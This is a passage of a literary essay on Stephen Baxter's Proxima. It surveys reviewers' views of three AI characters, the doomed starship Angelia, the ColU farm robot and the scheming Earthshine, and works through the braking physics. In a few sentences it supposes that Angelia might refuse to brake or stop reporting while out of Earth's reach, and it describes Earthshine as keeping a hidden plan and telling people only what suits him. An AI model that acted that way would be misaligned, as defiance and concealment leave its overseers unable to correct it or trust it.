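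Skran recognises the design as a version of Starwisp, which the physicist and novelist Robert Forward proposed in 1985. Starwisp was to be a mesh of fine wire, a kilometre across and weighing about twenty grams, that would ride a microwave beam to the stars. It had no way to stop, so it would have sent back pictures as it flew through the target system. Angelia has to brake because she must deliver a probe to study the planet, but nobody at the other end can point a beam at her. Proxima's own light is too weak to slow her, at less than one five-hundredth of the sun's.

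Dexter Cole, the lone astronaut who left for Proxima decades earlier, also rode a light sail but had a fusion rocket to slow him down. Kalinski calls that a "cockamamie way to do it" and compares it to ancient Greek ships that had both oars and a sail. His own design seems to use the ship's body in place of the rocket.

Angelia loses most of herself in slowing down because a moving ship can slow only by passing its momentum to something else, and in empty space the only thing available is part of the ship. If she coasts at speed v and throws pieces of herself forward at speed u, measured from the ship, then, ignoring relativity, the fraction of her that remains when she comes to rest is e^(−v/u). If u is a fifth of v, that fraction is e^(−5), or about 0.7%, and fewer than 7,000 of a million copies would arrive.

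Forward also devised a way to brake with light from home. The outer part of a sail breaks off, flies ahead and acts as a mirror, reflecting the beam back onto the inner part, which slows down while the mirror speeds away for ever. Whichever method Baxter had in mind, only a small part of the ship can stop, and the rest is lost.

Each report home could also kill some of Angelia's sisters. A radio message from Proxima spreads over an enormous area before it reaches Earth, so sending one takes a lot of power. A ship between the stars has no sunlight to draw on, and Angelia has no reactor or fuel tank, so she has little to use for power except her own substance.

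### What she learns, and what comes of it

Letson says that Angelia has her own chapters, in which she discovers "the nature and costs of her propulsion and communications systems". He calls what Kalinski did a betrayal and refers to a "destructive mechanism" in her design. If the mechanism works automatically, Kalinski didn't need her consent, and telling her the truth would not necessarily have endangered the mission, though it would have made the weeks on Mercury much harder for him.

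If she does have some control over it, his secrecy was a poor safeguard. Near Proxima, a radio message from Earth takes more than four years to reach her, so nobody there could reason with her or threaten her in time to change what she did. She could refuse to slow down and sail past the planet, or stop reporting. Kalinski would have been safer with a crew that had agreed to the plan before it left.

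Reviewers describe the betrayal but no revenge or mutiny after it. Letson says only that the crisis in the solar system eventually affects Angelia's story too. On Goodreads, Otherwyrld complains that her subplot "never really goes anywhere", and Carly says the book seems to leave her out for most of its length. A reader on the SFF Chronicles forum thinks her story adds only more science and a lot of talk.

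Niall Alexander, who wrote the Reactor review, liked these chapters much more. He calls them "tremendously memorable" and thinks Baxter makes an artificial point of view sympathetic. They reminded him of Peter Watts's story "Malak", about a combat drone whose ethical software eventually turns it against its own side, though he says Baxter doesn't go as far.

The copies of Angelia are awake, and once they have separate thoughts and experiences, the survival of one is little comfort to the next. Kalinski could argue that Angelia survives as long as one copy does, since they all start with the same memories and character, and that would be a decent argument if the copies were asleep. The novel gives its chapters to a numbered copy and calls her "fully aware", which is stronger than the "sentient to a degree" of Angelia's own account on Mercury. If the other copies are like her, the mission kills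 thousands of people.

Nobody in authority seems troubled by this. Prisco finds her treatment "very ruthless" and observes that AI rights are not high on anyone's agenda. Lex McGregor, who likes her, tells her that it makes no difference whether she is sentient, because sending an AI to a new world "doesn't count". The law does not protect her, because it bans machines like her from existing.

### The ColU

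The ColU has a much humbler job. Prisco describes it as a rover-like robot with a tool for every purpose. On Per Ardua the settlers must make soil before they can grow anything. The forum reader on SFF Chronicles gives the robot's shelf life as 25 years, about long enough for the settlers' first children to grow up and take over the work.

The ColU turns out to be the group's best scientist. The authorities never survey the planet properly, and the few people they leave to watch the settlers are soldiers. CTRandall, who started the forum discussion, found this so unlikely that he nearly stopped reading. Mark, on Goodreads, says that most of the settlers also ignore the native life at first, along with the ColU's findings about it.

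Those findings concern creatures very unlike any on Earth. Everything alive on Per Ardua is made of stems, standard parts that join to form trees, grazing animals and the builders. GamesRadar+ compares the animals to "predatory LEGO" because they take one another apart and use the pieces to make their young. A person looking for a face or a brain could easily fail to notice that such a creature has a mind.

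Letson says the ColU establishes that this life is sentient, though "strange and enigmatic". Kara.Reviews more cautiously calls the builders "possibly sentient". Moving the lake is their most impressive feat and looks like planning, but it isn't conclusive on its own, since beavers also move a lot of water. The ColU's long, patient observation is stronger evidence, and it was the only member of the group that took the builders seriously from the start.

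The forum reader thinks only the ColU shows "real intelligence and empathy for others", including the natives. Mårten Ericson complains that the humans take about twenty years to manage basic jobs like building a hut, and asks whether Baxter meant them to be such airheads. Ashleigh Compton (2015), in a review for Fresh Fiction, calls the ColU by far the funniest thing in the novel and enjoys its curiosity and its "almost parody-quality amount of sass".

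Reviewers mention no secret that the ColU keeps from the settlers. Its record on obedience is less clear. Whoever wrote the settlers' orders had assumed that the lake would stay in one place. When it moved, Yuri's family broke those orders to follow the water, and the ColU went with them. It could hardly have done its job otherwise, because a farm robot can't keep people alive beside a dry lake.

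According to Compton, the ColU is still working in the last chapters of *Proxima*, and the forum reader says the colony's story spans more than forty years, so the robot apparently lasts well beyond its 25 years. In *Ultima* it proves useful beyond farming. *Book Review: Ultima by Stephen Baxter* (2014) quotes the ColU identifying a Roman centurion's speech as "a lineal descendant of classical Latin" when he confronts Yuri and Stef. The Romans of that history have no computers, so the farm robot is one of the most advanced machines in their world.

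### Letson's pattern

Letson thinks the unifying theme of *Proxima* is that every expedition sacrifices or exploits its "thinking payload". Cole goes alone and can't come back. Angelia carries the means of her own destruction. The *Ad Astra* carries conscripts, and Mardina Jones is forced to join them. Letson also sees echoes of this theme in smaller episodes, such as other people's decisions to freeze Yuri.

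The pattern holds up well, and it undermines the official philosophy of incarnate-humanism. The authorities say that human presence is what matters, yet they treat the humans they send almost as badly as the machine. Later travellers find Cole's corpse. Letson leaves the ColU off his list, but it belongs there too, because its makers gave a thinking being a fixed working life and then left it on another planet.

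But his phrase "sacrifice or exploitation" covers very different wrongs. Cole's mission was famous for being one-way, and children grow up hearing about it. The conscripts had no choice, but most of them had briefings before they left Mars, and the planners wanted them to live. Angelia had no warning, and the plan depended on killing most of the copies that made her up. Her case is the worst of the three unless her copies matter much less than people do, and the chapters told by one of them make that hard to believe.

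### Three kinds of machine

The Register admired all three machine characters and said that each represents "a different vision" of what AI might become. It doesn't say what the visions are, but the plots suggest that Earthshine represents a machine powerful enough to do as he likes, Angelia a mind whose makers treat her as equipment, and the ColU a farm tool that gradually becomes a companion.

| | Earthshine | Angelia | The ColU |
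|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Nine uploaded human minds | A mind that Kalinski designed as a starship | A farm robot for settlers |
| What people tell it | Little that he can't find out for himself | The mission, but not its cost to her | Its job and the settlers' orders |
| What it tells people | As much as suits him | Freely explains what she is | What it learns, whether or not they listen |
| Whom it serves | Himself and his own plan | Kalinski and the mission's backers | Yuri and his family |

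Of the three machines, Earthshine is the only one made from human donors and the only one with a hidden plan, although his engineers hoped that a human origin would make a machine easier to trust. Angelia and the ColU are open with people. The machines' positions may explain this better than their origins. Earthshine could keep secrets because he had a fortress and powerful clients, while the ColU lives among a handful of people who can see what it does all day, and nobody knows how candid it would be if it had bunkers too.

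Angelia might have changed the most of the three, since she had the best reason to stop trusting people. But her story gets much less room than that of the ColU, the robot nobody expected much of, which goes on to the end of time with Earthshine.
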